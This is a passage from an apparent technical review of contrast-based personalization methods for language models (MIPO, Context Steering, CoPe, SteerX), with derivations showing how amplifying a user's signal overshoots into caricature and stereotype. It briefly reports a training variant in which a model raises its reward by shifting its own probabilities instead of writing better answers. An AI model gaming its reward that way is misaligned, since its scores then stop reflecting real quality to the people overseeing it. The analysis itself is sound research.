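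### Rewarding what the user's context makes more likely

Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), the method of Nam and colleagues, does without other people's texts. It needs only prompts and short descriptions of users, such as the doctorate in mathematics or the seventh grader's first encounter with probability. The model writes its own training examples:

1. It answers a prompt with the user's description in view. This is the preferred answer.
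2. It answers the same prompt with no description, or with that of a randomly chosen other user. This is the rejected answer.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, makes the first kind of answer more likely relative to the second.

No person compares the two answers. The first one wins because of how it came about, even if the second happens to be better.

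This amounts to training on a particular reward, which a short calculation reveals. Imagine seeing two answers, y₁ and y₂, and knowing that the model wrote one with the user's description and the other without any. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y₁ is the personalized one is

p(y₁ | prompt, user) × p(y₂ | prompt) / [p(y₁ | prompt, user) × p(y₂ | prompt) + p(y₂ | prompt, user) × p(y₁ | prompt)]

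Now give every answer the score

r(y) = log p(y | prompt, user) − log p(y | prompt)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt) gives exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)]. Reward models use the same formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing y₁. Training on MIPO's pairs is therefore like training on the choices of a person who scores answers by r. If the rejected answer comes from a random user's description instead of the prompt alone, the result is the same on average, because an answer without a description approximates a mixture over all users.

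The second term, log p(y | prompt), is the population baseline, so the reward is only the deviation from it. The average reward over users and answers is the mutual information in the method's name, which measures how much an answer reveals about the user it was written for. The mutual information is zero if everyone gets the same answer.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what this favours. A seventh grader asks for an explanation of random variables, and the model might give one of three answers.

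| Answer | Probability with the description | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general definition | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Example with two dice | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Fable about a gambling hamster | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.6 |

The definition gets no reward because anyone might have received it. The dice answer is the most likely one for this user, but the hamster fable gets over three times as much reward because it is a hundred times as likely with the user's description as without it. The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the model from always telling the fable. Here the reference model is also given the description, so the reward adds to existing personalization.

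Nam and colleagues compute the reward from the reference model, which stays fixed. They also tried computing it from the model in training. That model can raise its reward by shifting its own probabilities without writing better answers. This version did worse than MIPO in most tests. With one small model, 39.7% of answers were successful after this training, compared with 63.5% when the user's description was simply placed in the prompt.

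The same comparison works for individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) measures how much each token depends on the information about the user and focuses training on the tokens that depend on it most. This improved results by more than 10% on average, and by up to 68%, on LongLaMP, the benchmark that supplies C-BPO's longer writing tasks.

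### MIPO's gains by model size

Nam and colleagues used three datasets to compare MIPO with personalized prompting, where a model without MIPO training sees the user's description. PRISM and Community Alignment, which comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, record real users' choices between answers. GPT-4o inferred a description of each user's preferences from these choices. Multifaceted Bench has artificial descriptions. A larger language model judged the answers, and the table shows how often it rated them at least as high as a comparison answer. The comparison answer was the one a real user had chosen or, for Multifaceted Bench, one written by GPT-4o. In each cell, the first figure is for prompting and the second is for MIPO.

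| Model | Community Alignment | PRISM | Multifaceted Bench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 78.0%; 93.7% | 72.2%; 80.9% | 79.8%; 93.3% | 16% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.5%; 78.8% | 39.2%; 60.3% | 39.3%; 74.6% | 51% |
| Llama 3B | 78.0%; 90.3% | 76.8%; 83.4% | 83.3%; 94.8% | 13% |
| Qwen 3B | 76.0%; 80.3% | 49.5%; 60.3% | 63.1%; 74.6% | 14% |
| Qwen 7B | 78.5%; 81.5% | 58.2%; 58.8% | 70.2%; 73.8% | 3% |

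The average gain is relative, so Qwen 1.5B's 51% partly reflects its low score with prompting alone. For the largest model in the table, the gain was six prompts out of 200, one out of 194 and three out of 84, in a single training run. At that size, a reward that added a judge's rating to the contrast did better than MIPO on all three datasets, with scores of 86.0%, 64.4% and 78.6%. MIPO's figures are also slightly inflated, because Nam and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the rejected answers and report the best result for each model and dataset.

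In a separate test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Multifaceted Bench, four outside judges compared MIPO answers side by side with prompted answers and preferred MIPO's in 54% to 62% of cases. With only 84 test items, 54% could easily be chance, although all four judges favored MIPO. The small models probably had more to gain because they tended to overlook the user's description, while larger ones already take it into account.

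In the small models, most of the gain came from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Training Qwen 1.5B on the preferred answers alone did slightly worse than prompting on the two datasets from real users and no better on the third. The choice of rejected answers also mattered. On Multifaceted Bench, the same model reached 74.6% when the rejected answers were written without a user description and 56.0% when they were based on one random user's description, which is only a rough substitute for the average person. Replacing the rejected answers with random letters and numbers gave 34.5%, below prompting.

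MIPO also made outputs more varied on average. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a model's answers share, so a lower score means more variety. The score fell from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen 1.5B and from 0.420 to 0.393 for Llama 1B, but barely changed for Qwen 7B (0.310 to 0.309). Most of the drop came from Multifaceted Bench. On both datasets from real users, Llama 3B's answers became more alike, with self-BLEU rising from 0.311 to 0.329 and from 0.274 to 0.288.

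### What these scores leave out

For most of these tests, MIPO's judges were told to score each response from 1 to 5, with 1 "if the response is general" and 5 if it sufficiently addressed the user's preference. The instruction doesn't mention accuracy, so the witty falsehood from the earlier example could earn a 5 if the user likes wordplay, while a correct answer that would suit anybody deserves a 1. Because the judges look for nearly the same thing that the training rewards, higher scores show that MIPO does what its designers intended, but not that users are better off.

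In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks why a speaker in a dialogue says "I'm longing for a nice salad". The user has asked the model to be sensitive to dietary restrictions and cultural tastes when the subject is food. One of the MIPO-trained model's explanations is that the speaker might have a cultural preference for salads. This addresses the user's stated preference, but it is hard to see who would find it useful.

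Nam and colleagues checked their judges against the choices of real users and report agreement of about 92% to 94%, counting ties as agreement. The judges scored the user's chosen answer strictly higher in only 63% to 78% of cases. A useless judge can score well when ties count as agreement. A smaller model that gave almost every answer a 5 reached 100% on that measure and 6% on the strict one. Real preferences are hard to predict in any case. Nam and colleagues note that even the best reward models, given users' stated preferences or past conversations, predict only 60% to 62% of choices, where guessing would get 50%.

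Nam and colleagues also tested accuracy, but on different models. For mathematics and science questions, they trained models on the contrast between the right prompt and a random one, with no users involved, and accuracy mostly rose. This is encouraging for contrast as a training signal, but the tests didn't measure whether a model trained to suit individual users still gets its facts right.

DPL, DEP and C-BPO have a different limitation: their benchmarks measure ghostwriting. A model scores well by writing what the user would have written. In DPL's review of *Aquaman*, for example, the model had to invent an opinion of the supporting cast. Ghostwriting is the right test for a tool that drafts someone's emails, but people who ask an assistant a question seldom want the answer in their own voice.

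Imitation has a fixed target, the user's real review, so a generated review that exaggerates the user's style should lose points. MIPO's judges, by contrast, have no instruction to mark down an answer for being too personalized. In practice, though, word overlap is poor at detecting exaggeration. If a user writes one exclamation mark and the model writes five, the score hardly changes, and a low score doesn't show whether the model exaggerated the user's style or understated it.

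DEP's embeddings would allow a more direct check for overshoot. Researchers could measure how far the user's real review lies from other people's reviews of the same product, and whether the generated review lies farther in the same direction. None of the four methods' developers reported this comparison or asked the users which answer they would have preferred.

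## Strengthening the user's influence while the answer is written

When a developer builds a contrast into training, changing its strength requires retraining the model. Some methods instead apply the contrast while the model is writing, so the strength can be set separately for each answer. This makes it easy to run the same request at several strengths and see what amplification does. The experiments below test contrast methods directly, on written text, although most of them again measure ghostwriting.

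### Changing the scores before the choice

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. A separate step then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. Because this step is separate, developers can adjust the probabilities before it without changing the model. The examples below treat tokens as whole words.

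This use of contrast comes from contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weak model's scores from a strong model's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to removing background noise from a recording. The weak model favors the obvious words, so subtracting its scores leaves what the strong model adds. In personalization, the population baseline takes the place of the weak model.

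He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run one model twice for every word, once with a statement about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and once without it. Each word then gets the score

score = log p(word, with context) + λ × [log p(word, with context) − log p(word, without context)]

The part in brackets is the deviation, and λ is the contrast weight w. When λ is 0, the model reads the statement as an ordinary part of the prompt, and when λ is −1, the statement has no effect.

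CoPe, short for Contrasting Personal Preference, compares two models instead. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, start, like C-BPO, with a base model trained on other people's texts. An adapter for one person turns it into that person's user model. The score is

score = log p(word, user model) − α × log p(word, base model)

CoPe scores only words that are at least one tenth as probable as the top word under the user model. This plausibility cut-off comes from the original version of contrastive decoding, which used the same value, according to *PruneCD* (2025). Context Steering has no such cut-off.

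### "Good", "grand" or "sublime"

Suppose a user's review begins "The acting was", and three possible next words have the probabilities below. The last three columns show the user model's probability divided by the base model's probability raised to the power α. This ratio ranks words in the same order as CoPe's score, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers.

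| Word | User model | Base model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| grand | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3 |
| sublime | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 20 |

With greedy decoding and no contrast, the user model and the base model both write "good". This user is three times as likely as other people to write "grand", but the output doesn't show it. At α = 0.5, the model writes "grand" instead. This is an argument for some contrast, since always taking the top word hides any taste that isn't the user's most common choice. However, the model now writes "grand" every time, while the user would write "good" more often.

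Without the cut-off, "sublime" would have by far the highest score at α = 1, because it is 20 times as probable for this user as for others. The top word has a probability of 0.50, so the cut-off excludes any word below 0.05, including "sublime", and "grand" again has the highest score.

The two methods' settings look different, but they are closely related. Context Steering's score can be rewritten as

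(1 + w) × [log p(word, user) − w / (1 + w) × log p(word, base)]

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest. When the program always takes the top word, CoPe's α is therefore equal to w / (1 + w). An α of 0.5 corresponds to w = 1. As w grows without limit, α approaches 1, so α = 1 is the pure contrast objective, held back only by the cut-off. (If the program draws words at random, the factor 1 + w also affects how often each word appears.)

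The cut-off adapts to how certain the user model is of the next word. When the model is nearly certain, as in the middle of a fixed phrase, hardly any other words pass and the contrast has no effect. The contrast has more influence when many words are plausible. But a word needs only a tenth of the top word's probability to pass. If the user model gave "sublime" a probability of 0.06, α = 1 would select it even though "good" is eight times as likely. A wrong date could pass in the same way.

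### CoPe's gains and its mild settings

CoPe is the rival method that beat C-BPO only on Reddit posts. Bu and colleagues tested it on the same five writing tasks, using the 100 users with the longest histories. The table shows ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Paper titles | News headlines | Abstracts | Product reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.456 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
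| Plain personal tuning | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| CoPe | 0.461 | 0.184 | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.120 |

On average, CoPe scored 10.57% higher than the base model and 5.67% higher than personal tuning alone. Nearly all of the gain over personal tuning came from the three longer kinds of text, where CoPe scored 7% to 10% higher. On titles and headlines, the gain was between 1% and 2%.

Contrastive decoding accounts for only part of CoPe's gain, because the method also gives the user model an extra round of preference training, with the base model's least user-like attempts as the bad examples. On abstracts, contrastive decoding alone raised the score from 0.218 to 0.232, the extra training alone raised it to 0.230, and the two together raised it to 0.239. Contrastive decoding therefore raised the score by 4% to 6% on abstracts and by about 1% on headlines.

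Bu and colleagues used an α of 0.3 for titles and headlines and 0.1 for longer texts, which correspond to contrast weights of only about 0.43 and 0.11. When they varied α on headlines, the score peaked slightly at around 0.3 and dropped a little at higher values. They kept the cut-off at one tenth throughout, so it is unclear how much the score's stability depends on that cut-off.

The choice of base model also mattered. Contrasting the user model with the original Mistral model, which had not been trained on the task, gave the worst results. The difference between those two models includes everything the user model learned about writing headlines in general, so amplifying it strengthens much that has nothing to do with the user.

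A strong contrast may also make a model repeat its training text. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies the difference between a model and a version of it trained further on narrow material, and recovers some of that material word for word. A user model trained on someone's old reviews might likewise repeat them when the contrast is strong.

*SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retested CoPe on a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. CoPe beat personal tuning alone on ROUGE-L by 6% on abstracts, 17% on reviews and 2% on Reddit posts. However, a 32-billion-parameter model that had no information about the users scored higher than CoPe on the reviews and posts. On those two tasks, better general writing ability raised scores more than personal tuning and contrast together did for the small model.

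### Context Steering at higher strengths

He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate replies about films written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They chose films that didn't fit the user's favourite genre, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who enjoys comedies. Each of the 14 pairs of user and film had replies at λ = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, making 70 texts. Participants rated how personalized each reply was from 1 to 5, without knowing its λ. Ratings rose with λ, with a correlation of 0.67.

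Participants were told they didn't have to consider whether the replies were factually correct, so their ratings show that people notice the personalization, but not whether they would benefit from it. At λ = 0, the comedy fan learns that *Blade Runner 2049* may not be "a laugh-out-loud comedy". At the highest strength, the reply describes humorous exchanges between the film's androids, as well as comic relief in Jared Leto's "over-the-top and campy" delivery. The first reply is less personalized but more useful to someone deciding whether to watch the film.

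Evidence from automatic judges was mixed. GPT-4's choices between pairs of replies matched people's judgements up to 68% of the time, or 77% after tie-breaking. GPT-3.5, which scored replies one at a time, gave most of them a 3 or 4, and its scores did not clearly rise with λ.

Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the contexts tested expressed a taste that could conflict with accuracy, as a love of wordplay might. They were an irrelevant statement ("I am a middle school teacher"), a false one ("Math is not real") and a passage from *Jane Eyre*. He and colleagues also report little effect on coherence and variety, but they measured these only up to λ = 1. Over that range, coherence fell from 0.698 to 0.669 for news articles and rose from 0.680 to 0.684 for encyclopedia entries.

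When λ goes beyond about 4 in either direction, the text can break down. At λ = 6, an explanation of chip design for a mechanical engineer contained strings such as "yourselfoot ray happy". Other outputs ran words together or switched into foreign languages. The lack of a cut-off for improbable words probably contributes. A word that is very unlikely with the context can be far less likely without it, and a large enough λ amplifies that ratio until the word gets the highest score.

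The content can go wrong at strengths well below those that break the grammar. When a user introduced themselves as "a black person interested in science" and asked about Newton's second law, the model gave ordinary explanations at low strengths. At λ = 3, its example was a police officer running to stop the reader, and it calculated the officer's force, though the request had nothing to do with police. For a white user at the same strength, the example was a toy car. The difference between the runs with and without the context contains whatever the model associates with that context, including stereotypes, and λ multiplies all of it. In this case, a method meant to bring out one person's individuality made the answer more typical of the model's picture of a group.

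The same mechanism can work against stereotypes. With the context "All people should be treated equally regardless of age", a higher λ made models more likely to answer correctly that there was not enough information to answer a question about a grandson and grandfather. When the text did contain the answer to such questions, adding this kind of context made the models less accurate.

The least favourable result came from a test on real user histories, in which He et al. gave the model about two dozen of a person's past tweets as context and asked it to rewrite a sentence as that person would.

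| λ | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| −1 (history ignored) | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 (ordinary personalization) | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |

Reducing the history's influence helped, while increasing it made the tweets less like the person's own. He and his colleagues think the long history contained too much irrelevant information. For example, a tweet about a missed bus affects the model's next words but contains little about how the person writes.

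### Amplifying a narrower signal

Later methods try to separate the user's preferences from the rest of the history before amplifying anything. *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how probable each word in a user's past texts is with and without the user's other texts as context. It keeps the words that the other texts make much more probable, since those are likely to reflect a lasting habit. A language model turns these words into a short description of the user's style, and the method amplifies the effect of this description while the full history stays in the prompt.

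Zhao and colleagues compared this with Context Steering and with putting relevant past texts in the prompt. The table shows the average improvement over a model with no user information, across four measures of similarity to the user's real text.

| Model and task | Past texts in prompt | Context Steering | SteerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, reviews | 16.3% | 21.6% | 28.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, Reddit posts | 38.9% | 53.4% | 57.8% |
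| 14 billion parameters, reviews | 21.7% | 25.7% | 32.5% |
| 14 billion parameters, Reddit posts | 15.7% | 9.1% | 35.0% |

Context Steering beat ordinary prompting in three of the four settings, so amplifying a whole history can sometimes help. It did worse in the fourth, where SteerX gained most. The percentages look large partly because one of the measures, BLEU, starts from very low values. In the fourth setting, SteerX doubled BLEU but raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.265 to 0.306.

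*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the user's influence in individual attention heads, small components of the model that carry information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers switch off each head in turn and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting users' real texts. They then contrast the full model with a copy that lacks the most important heads, using the same formula as Context Steering. Both versions see the user's profile, so the contrast should isolate what these heads do with it.

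With all three models tested, the method did better than Context-Aware Decoding, which applies the formula to the whole context, on news headlines but worse on paper titles. Human judges compared 100 pairs of headlines and found this method's version closer to the user's profile in 40% of cases, against 34% for Context-Aware Decoding, a gap that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may overemphasize narrow patterns when a profile is noisy or incomplete. A better signal doesn't remove that risk, because a habit that appears in three saved texts may not appear in the next 300.

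Other methods shift the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the final probabilities, rather than adjusting the probabilities directly. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes part of this shift by subtracting the activations produced with other users' texts in the prompt. Without the subtraction, generated product reviews were clearly less like the real ones. The method also came first when GPT-5 was the judge, but one of the five criteria was how far a text departs from generic writing, which favours exaggerating the user's differences.

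### The strength that matched users best

Converting their settings into contrast weights (w) puts the experiments on roughly the same scale. SpecSteer, the method of Lv and colleagues, adds β times a small model's deviation to the scores of a large model that doesn't see the user's data. A β of 1 is therefore ordinary personalization, and w is β − 1. The conversion is looser for SteerX because it amplifies a description of the user instead of the full history.

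| Test | Measure | Best contrast weight |
|---|---|---|
| Context Steering, film replies | People's ratings of personalization | 3, the highest tested |
| Context Steering, tweets | Similarity to the user's text | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| CoPe, news headlines | Similarity to the user's text | about 0.4 |
| SteerX, Reddit posts | Similarity to the user's text | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| SpecSteer, longer texts | Similarity to the user's text | good from −0.5 to 1 |

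The best setting also varies with the model and task. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.7 for reviews and 0.75 for Reddit posts with their smaller model. Still, in every test that compared outputs with the user's own writing, the best weight was 1 or less, and in some, a little amplification worked better than none. Models apparently tend to make too little use of information about a user, much as Li and colleagues' recommender did before they gave the deviation extra weight.

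People's ratings of personalization, by contrast, were still rising at w = 3. These tests used different tasks and models, and none measured both these ratings and how well the answers fit the user on the same texts. But a developer who keeps raising the strength as long as users call the answers more personalized could easily go well past the point where the answers fit the user best.

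## Why the output can go further than the user

Overshoot doesn't require a faulty model, because it follows from the formula that most contrast methods lead to in their ideal form. Let p(answer | user) be the probability of an answer from a model that has information about the user, and p(answer | population) the probability of the same answer from a model that has none. Then

new probability ∝ p(answer | user)^(1 + w) / p(answer | population)^w

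Statisticians call this a tilted distribution. At w = 0, it is the user's own distribution. Higher values of w multiply each answer's probability by an extra factor, which is large if the answer is much more likely for this user than for others. The logarithm of the formula is the amplified reward from earlier, baseline + (1 + w) × deviation. So even a model with exact estimates of how often the user wants each kind of answer would generally produce those kinds in different proportions when w is above 0.

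Context Steering applies the formula to each word, using λ for w, and CoPe applies a rescaled version. Plain contrast between the user's texts and other people's, the method that C-BPO corrects, depends on the same ratio of probabilities. DPL and DEP do not belong to this family because their target is the user's real text.

### The contrast weight in MIPO

Nam and colleagues don't give a contrast weight for MIPO, but we can derive one from two formulas that have already come up. With ideal training, an answer's new probability is proportional to the reference model's probability × exp(reward / β). MIPO's reference model sees the user's description, so its probability is p(answer | user). The reward is the logarithm of p(answer | user) / p(answer | population). Substituting both gives

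new probability ∝ p(answer | user) × [p(answer | user) / p(answer | population)]^(1/β)

This is the tilted distribution with w = 1/β. Nam and colleagues set β to 0.1, so w is 10. In the decoding experiments that compared outputs with users' own writing, the best weight was never above 1.

The seventh grader's question about random variables shows how much this matters. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before and gives each answer's share of the three answers' combined probability.

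| Answer | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general definition | 33% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Example with two dice | 66% | 80% | 24% | 0% |
| Fable about a gambling hamster | 0.3% | 10% | 75% | 100% |

At w = 1, the contrast mostly helps, because it replaces general definitions with the dice example. At w = 2, the fable already dominates. If training reached its optimum with β at 0.1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model would be far too weak to prevent this.

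Real training stops well short of that. Nam and colleagues used a very low learning rate, the smallest of the three they tried, and usually went through the data once. The model also learns only from answers it wrote, and an answer with a probability of 0.001 is rarely among them. The variety of MIPO's answers changed only modestly, and almost not at all for the 7-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that the trained models were far below w = 10.

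Nam and colleagues' learning curves level off after 6,000 to 7,000 steps, but they show how often the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. A model can rank nearly every pair correctly while its probabilities are still far from the optimum. A better check would be to plot the change in each answer's log probability during training against the answer's reward. The slope would be the contrast weight the model had actually reached.

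### Overshoot on a scale of directness

Suppose we rate answers from 0 to 10 for directness. The population's preferences form a bell curve around 5, and one user's preferences form an equally wide bell curve around 6. The tilted distribution is then another bell curve of the same width, with its mean at

5 + (1 + w) × (6 − 5) = 6 + w

The average answer has a directness of 7 at w = 1 and 9 at w = 3. This user wanted slightly more direct answers than most people do, and gets some of the bluntest answers possible. If the curves have a standard deviation of 1, the user would want an answer at 9 or above only about once in 700 requests.

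The result changes if the curves have different widths. Let k be the variance of the user's preferences divided by the variance of the population's. Then

distance from the population mean = user's distance × (1 + w) / (1 + w − wk)

new variance = user's variance / (1 + w − wk)

Each cell below gives the new mean, then the width of the new curve divided by the width of the user's curve.

| User's curve compared with the population's | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
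|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 6.09; 0.85 | 6.14; 0.76 | 6.23; 0.55 |
| Equally wide | 6.5; 1 | 7; 1 | 9; 1 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 9; 1.63 | no valid result | no valid result |

With a broad population, the mean barely moves. It can't pass 6.33 however large w becomes, because very direct answers are no longer rare among other people. But at w = 3 the answers spread over only about half the range the user likes, so someone who occasionally wants a gentle reply will seldom get one. A broad population is probably the usual case when the baseline is a real average over people, since most individuals vary less than the whole group does.

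The bottom row, where the user's tastes are more varied than the population's, is the dangerous case. Even w = 0.5 moves the mean from 6 to 9. Once w reaches 1 / (k − 1), which is 0.8 here, the formula no longer describes a probability distribution, because its values add up to infinity. On a scale that ends at 10, the most probable answer at w = 1 would be 10.

An assistant could end up in this situation because most contrast methods use a model's default answers as the baseline, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that those answers are narrower than what people want. If a description of the user makes a model's answers more varied than its defaults, the bell-curve formula predicts large overshoot at small contrast weights. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on text.

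### Rarer users can be amplified more

The formula can't break down in this way if the baseline is a true average that includes people like the user. Suppose such people make up a share s of the population. Then

p(answer | population) = s × p(answer | user) + (1 − s) × p(answer | everyone else)

The last term can't be negative, so p(answer | population) is at least s × p(answer | user). Dividing gives

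p(answer | user) / p(answer | population) ≤ 1/s

The ratio reaches this limit when nobody else would ever get the answer. A contrast weight of w can therefore make an answer at most (1/s)^w times as probable as it was at w = 0.

| Share of users like this one | Limit at w = 1 | Limit at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

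Members of a large group are therefore fairly safe from exaggeration, while users with rare tastes have almost no protection. If a developer sets one contrast weight for everyone, it amplifies rare tastes much more strongly. Averaging also serves these users worst, so they can benefit most from contrast, but too much of it also harms them most.

The limit of 1/s holds if the baseline is a true average over users. In the hamster example, the fable is 100 times as likely with the user's description as without it. With a true average, a ratio that high is possible only if such seventh graders make up at most 1% of users. A language model given no description only approximates that average, and it may give an answer a far lower probability than the true average would, so the ratio can exceed 1/s.

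C-BPO deliberately removes the limit. To correct for preference overlap, it subtracts the estimated share of other people's texts that would also suit the user, so the comparison is only with unsuitable texts. In principle, the ratio can then grow without bound, but C-BPO helps limit this growth by preventing the corrected loss from falling below zero.

### How image generators end up at the edge

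Image generators rely heavily on the same contrast. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Classifier-free guidance computes each step twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Images that fit the prompt correspond to the user's preferences, and images in general to the population. Developers use guidance because the results look better and follow the prompt more closely.

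Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guidance doesn't produce images in the proportions given by the tilted distribution, though many people had assumed it did. In their simplest example, the data consist of two equally common classes that never overlap. Every point in the chosen class is twice as likely given the class as it is overall, which is the 1/s limit for a share of one half. Because this ratio is the same everywhere in the class, tilting should change nothing, whatever the value of w. But as guidance grows stronger, the samples pile up at the edge of the class furthest from the other class.

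They proved this for two classes on a line, one on each side of zero. As w grows, the probability that a sample lands near its class's outer edge approaches 1, and the region where it lands slowly shrinks towards that edge. If the classes are bell curves, which have no edge, the samples keep moving outwards as w grows. With means at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, almost all samples from the upper class land beyond √w once w is large.

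This happens because guidance applies the contrast while the images are still noisy, whereas the tilted distribution applies it to finished images. A noisy sample could still belong to either class, so the contrast pushes it away from the other class and past the edge of the data before later steps bring it back.

A sample that moves away from the data may never return if the model's estimates there are slightly wrong. For any error above zero, Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which strong enough guidance almost always produces samples outside the data. They suggest choosing the largest guidance strength, w, at which samples don't move away from the data and then return.

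Later work confirms that the sampling procedure adds to the overshoot. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compared guided samples with the ideal tilted distribution for two overlapping bell curves. Moderate guidance could bring the average sample closer to the centre of the right class, but at a setting equivalent to w = 4, the samples bunched too tightly and some fell where real data are rare. The mean of the ideal distribution moved much less because each class made up half the data, so the 1/s limit kept the ratio from exceeding 2.

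Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the model without a prompt is not a true average in practice, because its images are much worse than those made with a prompt. They represent the model without a prompt as a single bell curve and the model with a prompt as several clusters, each as wide as that curve and all equally far from its centre. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by 1 + w, as in the directness example with equal widths. It also pulls the samples towards a single point, the image the model produces when the initial noise is zero. The pull is limited, so variety shrinks without disappearing. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image generators.

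### What carries over to text

The theorems about guidance depend on noise, which ordinary language models don't use. But contrastive decoding also applies the contrast at each step rather than to the finished text, which can cause the same kind of drift.

Suppose Ann and Ben send equally many messages and always sign their own names. Ann starts half of her messages with "Hi" and half with "Hello". Ben starts 10% with "Hi" and 90% with "Hello". The signatures mean that Ben could not have sent any of Ann's messages, so each of her messages is exactly twice as likely for her as for the pair on average. Tilting whole messages would therefore leave her habits unchanged.

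A program that writes one word at a time has to choose the greeting before the signature. For Ann, "Hi" and "Hello" each have a probability of 50%, compared with 30% and 70% for the pair. If the program draws words at random from the tilted probabilities, it starts 70% of her messages with "Hi" at w = 1 and 93% at w = 3, although the ideal formula would keep the split even.

He and colleagues describe Context Steering as reweighting whole texts, which overlooks this difference. Their whole-text formula also uses the exponent λ, whereas their single-word rule implies 1 + λ.

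MIPO avoids this problem because it scores complete answers, so its target is the tilted distribution. It can still overshoot for the reasons the bell curves illustrate. The finding about small errors has not been proved for every contrast method, but it is relevant to all of them by analogy. A strong contrast favours answers that are very unlikely without the user's description, and a model's training data contains few examples from which to estimate such small probabilities.

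### The same ratio in human stereotypes

A well-known model of stereotypes by the economist Pedro Bordalo and co-authors has the same mathematical form. As Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness in representation*, the model starts from how representative a trait is of a group, meaning how common it is inside the group divided by how common it is outside. People then overestimate the traits that are most representative:

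believed share ∝ actual share in the group × (share inside / share outside)^ρ

ρ measures the strength of the stereotype and corresponds to w. The comparison group excludes the group being stereotyped, so the 1/s limit doesn't apply.

Red hair is a standard example. According to Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Using 2% as the comparison, the formula gives a believed share of 38% when ρ = 1 and 77% when ρ = 2. A strong enough stereotype therefore makes it seem that most people of Irish descent have red hair.

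The mistake starts from a real difference, which Bordalo and his co-authors call the "kernel of truth". A contrast objective is attractive because it also starts from a real difference, but both exaggerate that difference.

Context Steering, which uses a contrast method, shows the resemblance in an example where the user's description is "I am a toddler" and the question is about Newton's second law. With the context ignored, the model gives the formula F = ma. At λ = 0, it compares the law to "a super cool secret code" and talks about pushing a toy car, which seems a reasonable attempt. At λ = 3, the reply becomes a performance of talking to toddlers, in which the model shouts "WOWZA!", calls the user "you little TODDLER" and pretends to bounce them on its knee.

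### Models exaggerate political groups without a contrast objective

Jeoung and colleagues tested whether language models already exaggerate in this way. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves on scales such as public versus private health insurance. The researchers asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scales. They then fitted the formula

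predicted position = (1 + γ) × party's average − γ × other party's average

This is the equal-width bell-curve formula again, with γ as the contrast weight and the other party as the baseline. A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. The researchers also fitted the formula to answers about moral values from 919 people. None of the models had a contrast objective, so the study is about ordinary prompting.

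| Source of predictions | γ, political issues | γ, moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | not measured |

On political issues, every model exaggerated more than people did. The estimates are rough, with standard deviations between 0.71 and 2.19 for the models. On moral values, four models exaggerated less than on political issues, Qwen 2.5 72B exaggerated slightly more, and Llama 3 8B understated instead. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

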